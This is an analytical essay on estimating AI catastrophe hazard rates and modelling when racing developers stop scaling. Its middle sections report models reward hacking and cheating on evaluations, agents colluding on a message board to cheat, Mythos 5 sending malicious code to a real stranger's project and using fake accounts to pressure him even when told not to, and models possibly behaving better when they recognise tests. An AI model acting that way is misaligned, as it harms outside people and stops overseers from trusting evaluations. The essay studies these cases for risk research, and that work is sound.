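Most other surveys lack a usable pair of dates. One question in the largest recent survey of AI researchers, from 2023, asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, but didn't specify a time limit. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A hazard that grew exponentially forever would make the catastrophe certain, so a respondent who answers 5 percent must expect the growth to end. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean of 14.4 percent within 100 years from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. This implies an average hazard of 0.16 percent a year, but any κ can produce that average with a suitable λ0.

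Combining forecasts from surveys that define catastrophe differently can also make a difference in definitions look like growth in risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a panel of 272 experts who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. This is far higher than 1 percent by 2030, but the definitions differ. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the MIT panel counted losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, as well as a million deaths or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

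A λ0 fitted to older forecasts is the hazard rate at the time they were made. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks* describes a tournament on AI, nuclear and biological risks that ran from June to October 2022. If κ is 0.70, a modeller would have to multiply a λ0 fitted to that tournament's forecasts by about 14 to get the hazard rate for mid-2026.

The disagreement about λ0 is much larger than any of these corrections. The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for the sources of their disagreement. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. These probabilities correspond to cumulative hazards of 0.223 and 0.0012. If both groups accepted the same κ, their values of λ0 would differ by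 a factor of about 190.

### What a clean record can rule out

Expert estimates differ widely, and the historical record, which contains no AI catastrophe, sets only a loose upper bound on past risk. If the past cumulative hazard is Λ, the probability of no catastrophe so far is e^(−Λ), which falls to 5 percent when Λ is about 3. The record therefore rules out only values of Λ above about 3 at the 95 percent confidence level.

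What this implies for next year depends on κ, the hazard's growth rate. After ten years without a catastrophe, the upper limit on a flat hazard is 0.3 a year, so the probability of catastrophe in year 11 is at most 26 percent. If the hazard doubled every year instead, year 11's hazard would slightly exceed the total for the previous ten years. The upper limit on that total is about 3, so the limit for year 11 is also about 3, and the same record is compatible with a 95 percent chance of catastrophe that year.

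Those are upper limits, and a calculation with explicit beliefs gives more moderate numbers. Suppose an observer gives equal odds to a technology with no hazard and the one in the earlier example, whose hazard starts at 1 percent a year and doubles yearly. The dangerous technology has about a four-in-five chance of lasting four years without a catastrophe, so four such years should lower the observer's probability of the dangerous case from 50 percent to about 45. But the probability of a catastrophe in the coming year has risen from 0.7 percent at the start to about 9 percent, roughly 13 times as high.

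Survivors' records can also bias the estimate in a way that more data would not fix. If a thousand worlds faced the doubling hazard and the catastrophe were extinction, about 640 would remain after five years. Each would have recorded zero extinctions, so pooling their records would give an estimated hazard of zero.

Records of near misses are subject to the same selection. Suppose that serious accidents happen at random, six per decade on average, and that each has an even chance of ending the world. Survivors will then count only three per decade on average, because no one survives to record the others, and none of the accidents they know of will have ended the world. They will underestimate both how often accidents happen and how deadly they are. The distortion is much weaker for the catastrophe in the 2026 survey, because a world that had lost a tenth of its people would still have many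 left to record it.

### When nobody knows which world this is

The observer in the last example considered two possible worlds. More generally, the risk level can vary continuously across worlds. Suppose each world has the hazard Z·λ(t), where Z is a fixed number that differs between worlds, with mean 1 and variance σ². A world with Z = 2 is always twice as dangerous as the average. In 1979 the demographers James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard studied this problem for human mortality, where Z is a person's frailty. They assumed that Z follows a gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers and can take many shapes.

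The derivation is short. A world with a given Z survives to time t with probability e^(−ZΛ(t)). Averaging this over a gamma-distributed Z gives

S(t) = (1 + σ²Λ(t))^(−1/σ²)

The average hazard among the surviving worlds is the rate at which −log S rises, which is

average hazard = λ(t) / (1 + σ²Λ(t))

With an exponential hazard, once e^(κt) is large, the numerator is λ0·e^(κt) and the denominator is close to σ²(λ0/κ)·e^(κt). The exponentials and λ0 cancel, which leaves a plateau at κ/σ².

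If two equally likely worlds were as far apart as the concerned and sceptical groups, σ² would be just under 1. The table applies the formula to a hazard that starts at an average of 1 percent a year and doubles every year.

| Uncertainty about the risk level | Average hazard at year 5 | At year 10 | Plateau | Chance of surviving 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 1,024% | None | Under one in a million |
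| σ² = 1 | 22% | 65% | 69% | 6% |
| σ² = 4 | 11% | 17% | 17% | 36% |

The hazard keeps growing in each of these worlds, but the average levels off because the more dangerous worlds end first, leaving the safer ones behind. With σ² = 1, the average reaches half of its plateau only after about half of the worlds have ended.

A modeller may use the average hazard for a developer who accepts the gamma distribution and learns only that it is still alive. Such a developer should weigh next year's profits against this average, which is lower than λ(t). But a flattening average does not mean that the technology has stopped becoming more dangerous or that development can safely continue. The formula also ignores what developers may learn from test results and small accidents about which kind of world they are in.

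The plateau also depends on the shape of the gamma distribution near zero, where nobody has data. A gamma distribution always includes some worlds that are almost perfectly safe. If every world instead had at least a tenth of the average hazard, the average would grow exponentially again once only the safest worlds remained. If some worlds had no hazard, the average would fall to zero.

This also affects the experts' forecasts. Someone who is unsure of λ0 and gives one probability for each date is reporting an average over worlds, so the κ fitted to those answers is lower than the κ they expect in any particular world. In the rapid scenario, the hazard could therefore be growing within each world even though the average is almost flat. But that would take a lot of uncertainty about λ0, since with κ at 0.1, a plateau of 0.22 percent a year requires σ² of about 45, which means that nearly all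 the danger is in a small fraction of worlds. The gamma model also can't explain the slow scenario, where the hazard rises and later falls, because its average hazard either only rises or only falls towards the plateau.

### Capability growth as a stand-in

Since forecasts and survival leave κ so uncertain, a modeller might prefer to estimate it from something measurable, most obviously capability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half of the time. On the version of its tests that METR (2026) introduced in January, the horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days from 2023 onwards.

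The faster rate corresponds to growth of about 1.9 a year. Used directly as κ, it would multiply the hazard by seven every year. But the hazard need not grow in proportion to the horizon. If it rises as the horizon to the power α before protection, and σ is again the growth of safety knowledge rather than the variance above, then

κ = 1.94α − σ

In Gan's scenario, σ is about 1.03 a year. If α = 1, κ is 0.90 and the hazard more than doubles each year, but if α = 0.5, κ is −0.06 and the hazard slowly falls. The time-horizon data contain no information about α, σ or λ0.

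Even the capability trend is less certain than it looks. On METR's previous tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165.3 days, so changing the tasks raised the apparent growth rate from 1.5 to 1.9 a year. The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. R&D World reports that the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR scored cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it scored them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The cheating may well matter more than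 the horizon for a study of danger, which is a reason to look at misbehaviour directly.

### Counting incidents

AI companies and testers now publish cases in which their systems misbehaved, and a rising count could look like a rising hazard. It helps to split the count into its parts:

published incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share detected × share published

Suppose that use doubles in a year, better monitoring raises the share of incidents detected from a quarter to a half, and the systems behave exactly as before. Published incidents will quadruple. The doubling from wider use is arguably real growth in danger, since there are more occasions for something to go wrong, but the doubling from better monitoring only means that fewer incidents go undetected.

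Incident counts depend heavily on the unit of counting. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. It found such behaviour in 10 of the test's 122 runs and catalogued 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A dataset could therefore record the same event as 1 incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. The agents had also been given a hacking task, which is an unusual situation, so the rate of 10 in 122 does not show how often agents do this in ordinary use.

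Detecting incidents takes a lot of work. After four incidents of its own, Anthropic scanned old transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four came from evaluations that one outside partner had built, in which a configuration error connected Claude to the real internet. Because the incidents share a cause, they are closer to one observation than to four.

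OpenAI's best-known case is even harder to count. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, named after a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents set up a message board and worked together on ways to cheat. METR's investigation covered more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents that METR considered often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from the records. The case would count as one incident in any list, but it may be more informative about danger than a dozen minor ones.

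To convert any such count into a hazard rate, a modeller would need the probability that an incident becomes a catastrophe. No incident has become one so far, and that probability could change with capability even if the count stays the same.

### Rates of cheating

A rate per test avoids some of these problems, because the tester controls the number of attempts and checks each one equally closely. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks. One measures how often agents exploit a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least across the 25 scenarios, at 0.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent, while some models from Google, SpaceX, Nvidia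 and others scored 10 percent or more.

Despite the tracker's name, these percentages are not hazard rates. They have no unit of time, and they come from different companies' models at about the same date, so they don't give a growth rate. Total cheating can also rise while the rate falls. If a model that cheats 4.1 percent of the time is replaced by one that cheats 0.8 percent of the time, and people use the new one ten times as much, the number of dishonest actions nearly doubles. Gray Swan similarly points out that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day.

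The level also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11 percent on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. Opus 5.5 was again among the most honest models, so the two benchmarks may produce more similar rankings than rates.

Whether cheating grows with capability is disputed. UK AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model in its own cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat at least sometimes, but it saw no clear trend with capability. It thinks the details of training matter more. Rogero (2026) argues in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that models increasingly cheat on tests, and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. UK AISI also points out that the consequences of cheating could grow even if its rate stays the same,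 because a more capable model may be harder to catch and may do more damage. In that case, the hazard would rise without any change in the measured rate.

### Newer models that attack less

The most encouraging evidence comes from UK AISI's follow-up to its July incident, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press him to accept it. UK AISI published its main findings in October 2026. The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario began with a hacking task that earlier attempts had failed to complete, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

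Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, up from 8 percent for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8. The rate then fell to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. OpenAI's rate rose over successive versions, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. If attack rates were hazard rates, the sign of κ would depend on which company and which pair of models the modeller picked.

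The fall at Anthropic may also reflect better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning its willingness to act as its developers intend, in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour. For GPT-6 Astra, the test could instead overstate bad behaviour, because the model stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might act more carefully if it thought they were real. The doubt about test recognition also applies to Gray Swan's lowest scorer, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that this model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

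Low attack rates can also reflect a lack of ability. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back from an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account. The other five models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero may therefore mean that it couldn't find a way, in which case a more capable model with the same inclinations would attack more often. This is one way capability could raise the hazard, but an attack rate alone doesn't separate ability from inclination.

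Even for a single model, the rate varies widely with the situation. In replays of the original incident, the researchers edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person who was not involved in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's separate replays produced an attack rate of 83 percent for Mythos 5 and between 0 and 13 percent for three other models. Mythos 5's rate therefore ranged from 12 to 100 percent depending on the setup, and a catastrophe would presumably come from a situation that no one had tested.

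It is more promising to use such data to assess each component of the hazard separately. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* separates three questions: whether a developer's systems are misaligned, whether they could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It also covers whether training has merely suppressed the evidence of worse misalignment. Attack and cheating rates help answer the first question, monitoring tests the second, and time horizons part of the third. Nobody has yet shown how to combine the answers into a chance of catastrophe per year. Until someone does, λ0 and κ remain assumptions, and a modeller should try a wide range of both, including negative values of κ, before relying on the model's prediction of when developers stop.

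## Putting the hazard into developers' payoffs and finding where they stop

A rising hazard ends a race only if it changes what the developers want to do, so a model has to include the hazard in their profits. The baseline game in *Racing to Ruin* has two identical developers that start with equal capability and gain one unit of it per unit of time until they stop. A developer's capability therefore equals the time it has spent in the race. Neither developer can slow down, and stopping is permanent and immediately visible to the rival.

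The assumption that stops are final is a strong one. Fudenberg and Koh defend it in an August revision of the paper, arguing that a developer would have to rebuild its teams, infrastructure and organisation before restarting, which may take too long to matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets developers choose their pace throughout.

The hazard depends only on the frontier, so a rival close behind the leader adds no danger. A catastrophe reduces both developers' profits to zero forever. If both stop before one happens, the danger ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built. This is step hazard, since danger comes only from advancing. Fudenberg and Koh also describe the hazard as an unknown threshold that triggers the catastrophe when the frontier crosses it. Any capability level the frontier has already passed is then known to be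 safe, and a developer can stay there indefinitely.

Let x(s) be a developer's own capability at time s and y(s) its rival's. Its profit per unit of time, π(x, y), rises with x and falls with y. The developer's expected payoff is

payoff = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rs − Λ(s)) · π(x(s), y(s)) ds

The cumulative hazard Λ(s) grows while at least one developer is scaling and stays constant after both have stopped. A developer that stops first therefore can't end the danger alone. Its capability is frozen while its rival keeps adding to the risk and taking its customers.

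### Why the discount rate drops out

Suppose the rival has already stopped, and the remaining developer plans to continue until time T. Write w(s) for the weight e^(−rs − Λ(s)), counting from now. The developer collects profits until T and then a safe, constant profit forever, which is worth π(T)/r at time T:

V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ w(s)·π(s) ds + w(T)·π(T)/r

The weight shrinks at the rate r + λ. Continuing a little longer therefore changes the value by

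V′(T) = w·π − (r + λ)·w·π/r + w·π′/r

The first term cancels against the part of the second that contains r, which leaves

V′(T) = (w·π/r) · (π′/π − λ)

The term π′/π is the scaling gain, the proportional rise in profit from advancing a little further. Everything in front of the bracket is positive, so the developer should continue while its scaling gain exceeds λ(t) and stop when the two are equal.

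For example, a developer that earns $10 billion a year and discounts at 5 percent has a business worth $200 billion if it stops today. If its scaling gain is 30 percent a year, another month of scaling adds about $5 billion. If the hazard is 20 percent a year, the expected loss from that month is about $3.3 billion, so the developer continues. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the business is worth $100 billion and both amounts halve, so the developer still continues. The discount rate doesn't affect the decision because the gain and the loss are both permanent changes to the same stream of profits.

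A very patient developer would therefore stop at the same point, so impatience doesn't explain why a developer in this game accepts a high hazard. This result depends on scaling being free. If development costs C per year, the same calculation gives the stopping rule π′/π = λ + rC/π, which includes the discount rate r. With a discount rate of 10 percent, a developer that spends as much on scaling as it earns in profit would stop once the hazard was within 0.1 a year of its scaling gain. Including development costs would therefore shorten the race. The discount rate also matters if the danger persists after development stops, because stopping then no longer protects the profits.

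### A ceiling and a floor

While two developers are still active, each one's scaling gain depends on where its rival is. Fudenberg and Koh show that the frontier must end between two points, both given by the rule above, though they do not solve for every equilibrium.

The stopping ceiling is the point at which the scaling gain of two developers who are level with each other falls to equal the hazard. A developer would stop there if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. No other belief makes the profits from continuing look larger, so a hazard that outweighs even those profits is high enough to end the race.

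The proof works backwards. Suppose the frontier has reached the ceiling and one developer has stopped, there or earlier. The other developer's gain from scaling is now no higher than the hazard, and going further would only make the comparison worse, so it stops at once. Now suppose both are still scaling at the ceiling. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too, which leaves them level and ends the danger. Even in the best case, where the rival stays put, the extra profit from continuing would not make up for the extra risk, and a rival that kept scaling would make things worse, so both stop.

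The argument doesn't depend on promises or enforcement, but it does require each developer to see immediately when the other stops and to trust the other to respond rationally. It also extends to more than two developers, since each one that stops at the ceiling can expect the rest to stop in turn.

The stopping floor is the point where the monopolist described earlier, whose rival never leaves the start, would stop. Once one developer has stopped, the other continues at least to the floor, because a more advanced rival never lowers a developer's scaling gain. The frontier could end below the floor only if both developers stopped at the same instant. But a developer that expected its rival to stop at that instant would do better to wait a moment and then continue alone.

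The same temptation rules out a joint stop below the ceiling, so only two kinds of equilibrium are possible. Either both developers stop at the ceiling, or they stop at different times and both stop below it. One developer can't stop early in equilibrium while the other continues to the ceiling, because the early stopper would face the same danger if it continued to the ceiling too, and it would end up level with its rival instead of behind.

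### The score contest

To get numbers, a modeller has to specify how profit depends on the two capabilities. In the score contest, one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a developer earns a share of a prize:

profit = A₀·e^(βx) · share, where share = e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy))

The prize grows at rate β with the developer's own capability. The contest weight γ determines how much a lead matters. If γ is 1 and the unit of time is a year, a developer a year ahead gets 73 percent and its rival 27 percent. At γ = 2 the split is 88 to 12, and at γ = 0 each gets half regardless of who leads.

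Taking the logarithm of profit and differentiating with respect to x gives the scaling gain:

scaling gain = β + γ·(1 − share)

The second part comes from taking customers from the rival, so it shrinks as the developer's share approaches 100 percent. The scaling gain is β + γ/2 when the two developers are level and β + γ/(e^(γt) + 1) when the rival is still at zero. If both advance together, neither gains share and their profits grow only at the rate β, so if they coordinate, they stop when the hazard reaches β.

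Take β = 0.3, γ = 1, a risk level λ0 of 0.2 a year and a hazard growth rate κ of 0.4. An exponential hazard has a convenient property here. Since Λ(t) = (λ0/κ)(e^(κt) − 1), the cumulative hazard at the stop is

Λ = (hazard at the stop − λ0) / κ

Fudenberg and Koh derive the ceiling and floor for this contest but do not turn them into catastrophe probabilities. The comparison below comes from putting the numbers into their conditions.

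| Where the frontier stops | Hazard at the stop (per year) | Years of scaling | Cumulative hazard | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated stop | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Stopping floor | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.57 | 44% |
| Stopping ceiling | 0.80 | 3.5 | 1.50 | 78% |

The parameters are illustrative, and a starting hazard of 20 percent a year is far above most forecasts. With these values, racing to the ceiling raises the probability of catastrophe by 56 percentage points compared with a coordinated stop and by 34 points compared with a single developer facing an idle rival.

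In this case the race does go to the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh examine an equilibrium in which one developer is expected to stop first, with the same β, λ0 and κ and a discount rate of 10 percent. The two developers stop together at the ceiling until γ reaches about 1.8, and one drops out early only in steeper contests. At γ = 1, their conditions imply that a developer planning to stop first always gains by stopping a little later, whatever the discount rate, so no equilibrium ends short of the ceiling.

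The developers don't profit from this. If stopping together at the start is worth 100 to each of them, again with a discount rate of 10 percent, the coordinated stop is worth 105 and the race to the ceiling is worth 73. Racing to the ceiling therefore leaves each worse off than if neither had started. But a developer that stopped alone at the start would get only 21, because its rival would continue to the floor and take 87 percent of the market, at a 44 percent risk of catastrophe to both. The rival would get 169.

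### A lower starting hazard can mean more risk

Both bounds come from comparing a scaling gain with the hazard, so a higher hazard at every level of capability can only move them earlier. The effect on total risk is less intuitive, because developers scale further when the technology is safer.

| λ0 | κ | Coordinated stop | Floor | Ceiling | Years to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 22% | 44% | 78% | 3.5 |
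| 0.02 | 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 86% | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 39% | 54% | 95% | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 12% | 34% | 53% | 1.7 |

Cutting the risk level λ0 by a factor of ten raises the probability of catastrophe at all three stopping points. The hazard at the ceiling is still 0.8, because the scaling gain hasn't changed. The developers take longer to get there, and they accumulate hazard while the rate rises from 0.02 to 0.2 as well as afterwards.

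This matters for safety measures that lower the hazard by a fixed proportion. Halving λ0 from 0.2 to 0.1 would cut the probability of catastrophe from 78 to 53 percent if the developers still stopped after 3.5 years. But they now continue for another 1.7 years, until the hazard is back at 0.8, and the probability rises to 83 percent. The measure still lowers the risk of reaching any given capability, and the world gets more advanced technology if it survives. Making the race safer overall would take a limit on how far the developers go, or a change in how much they gain from going further.

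For small λ0, the cumulative hazard at the ceiling is close to (β + γ/2)/κ, which doesn't depend on λ0. This helps modellers somewhat, because λ0 is the parameter forecasters disagree about most. Two readers who put the starting hazard at 0.2 percent and 0.02 percent a year should expect almost the same total risk from this race, but at different dates, provided they agree on κ and on how profits respond to capability.

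A higher κ makes every stop come earlier and lowers the total risk, because the hazard spends less time at each level as it rises. In the table, doubling κ from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts the probability of catastrophe at the ceiling from 78 to 53 percent. Safety research that only slows the hazard's growth therefore prolongs the race and raises the total risk. But if research makes the hazard fall, with λ0 at 0.2 and κ at −0.4, even an endless race carries only a 39 percent chance of catastrophe.

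The extra risk from racing has a simple form. Subtracting the cumulative hazard at the coordinated stop from that at the ceiling gives

(β + γ/2 − λ0)/κ − (β − λ0)/κ = γ/(2κ)

The prize's growth and the risk level both cancel out of the difference. In the example the difference is 1.25, so racing to the ceiling multiplies the chance of survival by e^(−1.25), or about 0.29. If γ is zero, developers have no customers to take from a rival and the coordinated stop, floor and ceiling coincide, so competition for market share accounts for the whole difference between racing and coordinating in this contest.

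The formula holds only if both stopping points come after the start. If λ0 is 0.4, two coordinating developers stop immediately and run no risk, because the hazard already exceeds β. Two racing developers still continue until the hazard reaches 0.8, with a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. So developers can find it worthwhile to race for a technology so dangerous that they would not develop it if they coordinated.

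### When the hazard is flat

If κ is zero, the hazard stays at λ0 however far developers scale. In the score contest, the gain from scaling is also constant, at β + γ/2, when two developers are level. The ceiling is therefore zero if λ0 is at least β + γ/2 and infinite otherwise, so a tiny change in a parameter can switch it from one to the other.

Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.5 a year. Coordinating developers would stop at once, since their joint gain is only 0.3. A developer facing an idle rival would stop after 1.4 years, by which time the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent. For two level developers, the scaling gain is 0.8 and the ceiling is infinite. An infinite ceiling alone doesn't mean that they race forever, but at a discount rate of 10 percent, racing on is worth 3.3 years of current profit and stopping first is worth only about 2.4, even though the danger never ends. An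 endless race is therefore an equilibrium, and it makes catastrophe certain.

A race can still stop under a constant hazard if the scaling gain falls. Fudenberg and Koh's other main example is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. Capability lowers each firm's costs, and the benefit of a further reduction shrinks as costs approach zero. In their calculation with a constant hazard of 0.5, the floor is at 0.51 units of time and the ceiling at 0.59, which correspond to catastrophe probabilities of 23 and 25 percent. Coordinating firms would not start, so the race is still harmful, but the range of predicted risk is narrow.

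A larger market brings both points forward, because firms with high margins have more to lose in a catastrophe and gain proportionally less from another cost reduction. The score contest has no such effect, because each step raises the prize by the same percentage however large it already is. A forecast from this kind of model therefore depends on whether AI developers' profits will keep growing by a steady percentage as their systems improve. If they do, only a rising hazard can stop the race, but if returns diminish quickly, the race may end well before the hazard becomes extreme.

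### Relaxing the assumptions

The developers in this game know the hazard curve exactly, or at least agree on the odds of crossing the threshold at each level of capability. Real forecasters disagree by a factor of more than a hundred. If both developers in the first example believe the hazard is half its true value, they stop when they think it is 0.8 but it is really 1.6, and the probability of catastrophe is 97 percent instead of 78. If they believe it is twice its true value, they stop at a true hazard of 0.4, and the probability is 39 percent. If they disagree, the more optimistic developer is likely to determine how far the frontier goes, since it can continue after the other has stopped.

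Uncertainty can also give developers a reason to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when competing firms deploy a risky AI system. They find that a first-mover advantage can produce a race to the bottom, particularly when the firms' technologies are similar. But firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience, which can make deployment slower than joint profits would justify. This can't happen in the baseline game, because the only failure ends everyone's profits and leaves nobody to learn from it. The incentive to wait is more plausible for accidents that damage one developer but let the other learn from them.

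The risk also rises with the number of developers. If n level developers share the prize by the same formula, each has a share of 1/n and could still take the rest, so the scaling gain is β + γ(1 − 1/n). In the example, the probability of catastrophe at the ceiling rises from 78 percent with two developers to 85 percent with three and 89 percent with five. Coordinated developers would still stop at a hazard of 0.3. Most of the added risk therefore comes from having a second developer, and merging five developers into three would lower the probability of catastrophe by only about four percentage points.

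The game is harder to extend to unequal developers. Only the frontier creates danger, so a developer that is behind can catch up with a stopped leader at no risk, and it has every reason to. The leader would lose its advantage before its rival had to consider the hazard, which makes stopping while ahead less attractive. This problem never arises when two developers start together and move at the same speed. Leaving it out is a serious gap if the aim is to model a race in which one country or company has a clear lead.

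The game also gives no weight to people outside the race. Suppose a developer instead counted harm to others as m times its own loss. Its stopping rule would become

scaling gain = (1 + m)·λ

With m = 1, a developer level with a frozen rival would stop at a hazard of 0.4 instead of 0.8. With m = 3, it would not advance from the start, because four times the initial hazard of 0.2 is 0.8. A catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity would presumably do other people harm worth far more than three times the developers' profits. So in this example, even modest concern for that harm, or legal liability that somehow remained enforceable, would change the outcome more than halving the initial hazard would. Developers who coordinate on when to stop still leave this harm out, and in the example the two accept a 22 percent chance of catastrophe for a gain in value of about 5 percent.

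### When a shared threshold restrains its users

Environmental economists have studied a similar problem, in which several users share a resource that collapses if they take too much. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, gives the example of a freshwater reservoir. Rain refills it every year, but if the water level falls too low, salt water gets in and ruins it permanently. The threat of collapse can hold the users back even if nobody enforces an agreement.

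If everyone knows where the threshold is, there may be two equilibria. In the cautious one, the users share the largest safe amount forever. A user that took everything left in the reservoir would have one very good year but lose its share in all later years, so nobody wants to deviate if the safe amount is large enough and the users are patient enough. In the aggressive equilibrium, everyone empties the reservoir at once. This equilibrium always exists, because a user that expects the others to do this has no reason to hold back.

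With an unknown threshold, the users know only that the amount they have taken so far is safe. In Diekert's cautious equilibrium, they either stay at that amount forever or increase it exactly once and then stay at the new level. Splitting the increase into smaller steps would delay the benefit without reducing the risk, because the chance of crossing the threshold between two levels doesn't depend on the number of steps. The more the users can already take safely, the smaller the increase, since they have more to lose and less to gain.

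His worked example can be used to compare groups of different sizes. In it, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the reservoir's full capacity, a payoff loses 20 percent of its value with each period of delay, and well-being rises with the square root of consumption. If the users already know that taking 40 percent of capacity is safe, his formulas give the following results for the cautious equilibrium.

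| Number of users | Total use after the increase | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% of capacity | 0% |
| 2 | 43% | 6% |
| 5 | 58% | 31% |
| 10 | 83% | 72% |

Each user keeps all of the extra water it takes in the first period but bears only its share of the loss if the reservoir collapses. Users therefore take larger risks when there are more of them, much as the ceiling rises with more developers. But if the known safe level is 65 percent of capacity instead of 40, even ten users stay within it without any agreement, exactly as a single owner would.

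The score contest never produces that result at an interior stop unless γ is zero. The models differ because one user's extra water in Diekert's baseline model doesn't reduce anyone else's safe share, so users harm each other only by risking a collapse. An AI developer that advances also takes its rival's customers, and the rival has to keep scaling just to hold its position. Diekert's model comes closer to this in an extension where the resource no longer refills, so each user also leaves less for the others. The threat of collapse then can't bring about the best outcome, but it may still limit extraction for a time. The rising hazard similarly limits scaling in the score contest, where developers would never stop without it but still stop too late.

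The aggressive equilibrium is the more worrying part of the comparison. In Diekert's example with ten users, caution can be the better choice over a wide range of safe levels, even for a user who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that all the others will be aggressive. But he cites laboratory experiments by Bochet and colleagues (2013) in which participants in a related game failed to coordinate on the cautious equilibrium. He suspects that they may have been unable to communicate, and communication has helped groups in other threshold experiments.

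His users choose at the same time in each period, so a user can't show the others that it has held back before they empty the reservoir. In Fudenberg and Koh's baseline game, a developer that stops at the ceiling can count on its rival to see this and stop too before any more danger builds up. Developers therefore won't race past a finite ceiling merely because each expects the other to keep going.

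## When the danger remains after development stops

The baseline game assumes that after both developers stop, they keep earning from their systems, which no longer endanger anyone. This assumption is convenient, but people will keep using the technology. In the conclusion and online appendix of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with a state hazard, which still rises with the frontier but stays at its peak forever after the last developer stops.

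A developer that stops at T then earns a constant profit under a constant hazard. That is worth π(T)/(r + λ(T)), where the baseline had π(T)/r. With a frozen rival and the same weight w(s) as before, the value of continuing until T is

V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ w(s)·π(s) ds + w(T)·π(T)/(r + λ(T))

V′(T) = w·π − (r + λ)·w·π/(r + λ) + w·π′/(r + λ) − w·π·λ′/(r + λ)²

The first two terms cancel, which leaves

V′(T) = (w·π/(r + λ)) · (π′/π − λ′/(r + λ))

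Once development stops, the business is worth π/(r + λ). Going further raises that value as long as π grows proportionally faster than r + λ. The developer therefore continues until its scaling gain falls to λ′/(r + λ), instead of to λ. Only the increase in hazard counts against continuing, because the developer faces the current hazard either way.

The earlier developer earns $10 billion a year, discounts at 5 percent, and has a scaling gain of 30 percent under a hazard of 20 percent a year. If it stops, its business is now worth $40 billion instead of $200 billion. Another month of scaling adds about $1 billion through higher profits. If the hazard growth rate κ is 0.4, that month raises the permanent hazard enough to reduce the value of the business by about $1.07 billion, so the developer stops, whereas in the baseline it would have continued. At κ = 0.3 the loss is only $0.8 billion,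 so it continues.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that this rule caps the frontier in every equilibrium, with any number of developers. The frontier goes no further than the point where the scaling gain for developers who are level with each other first falls to λ′/(r + λ). The proof works backwards from the last active developer, as in the baseline, and requires the scaling gain minus λ′/(r + λ) to fall steadily as a developer advances.

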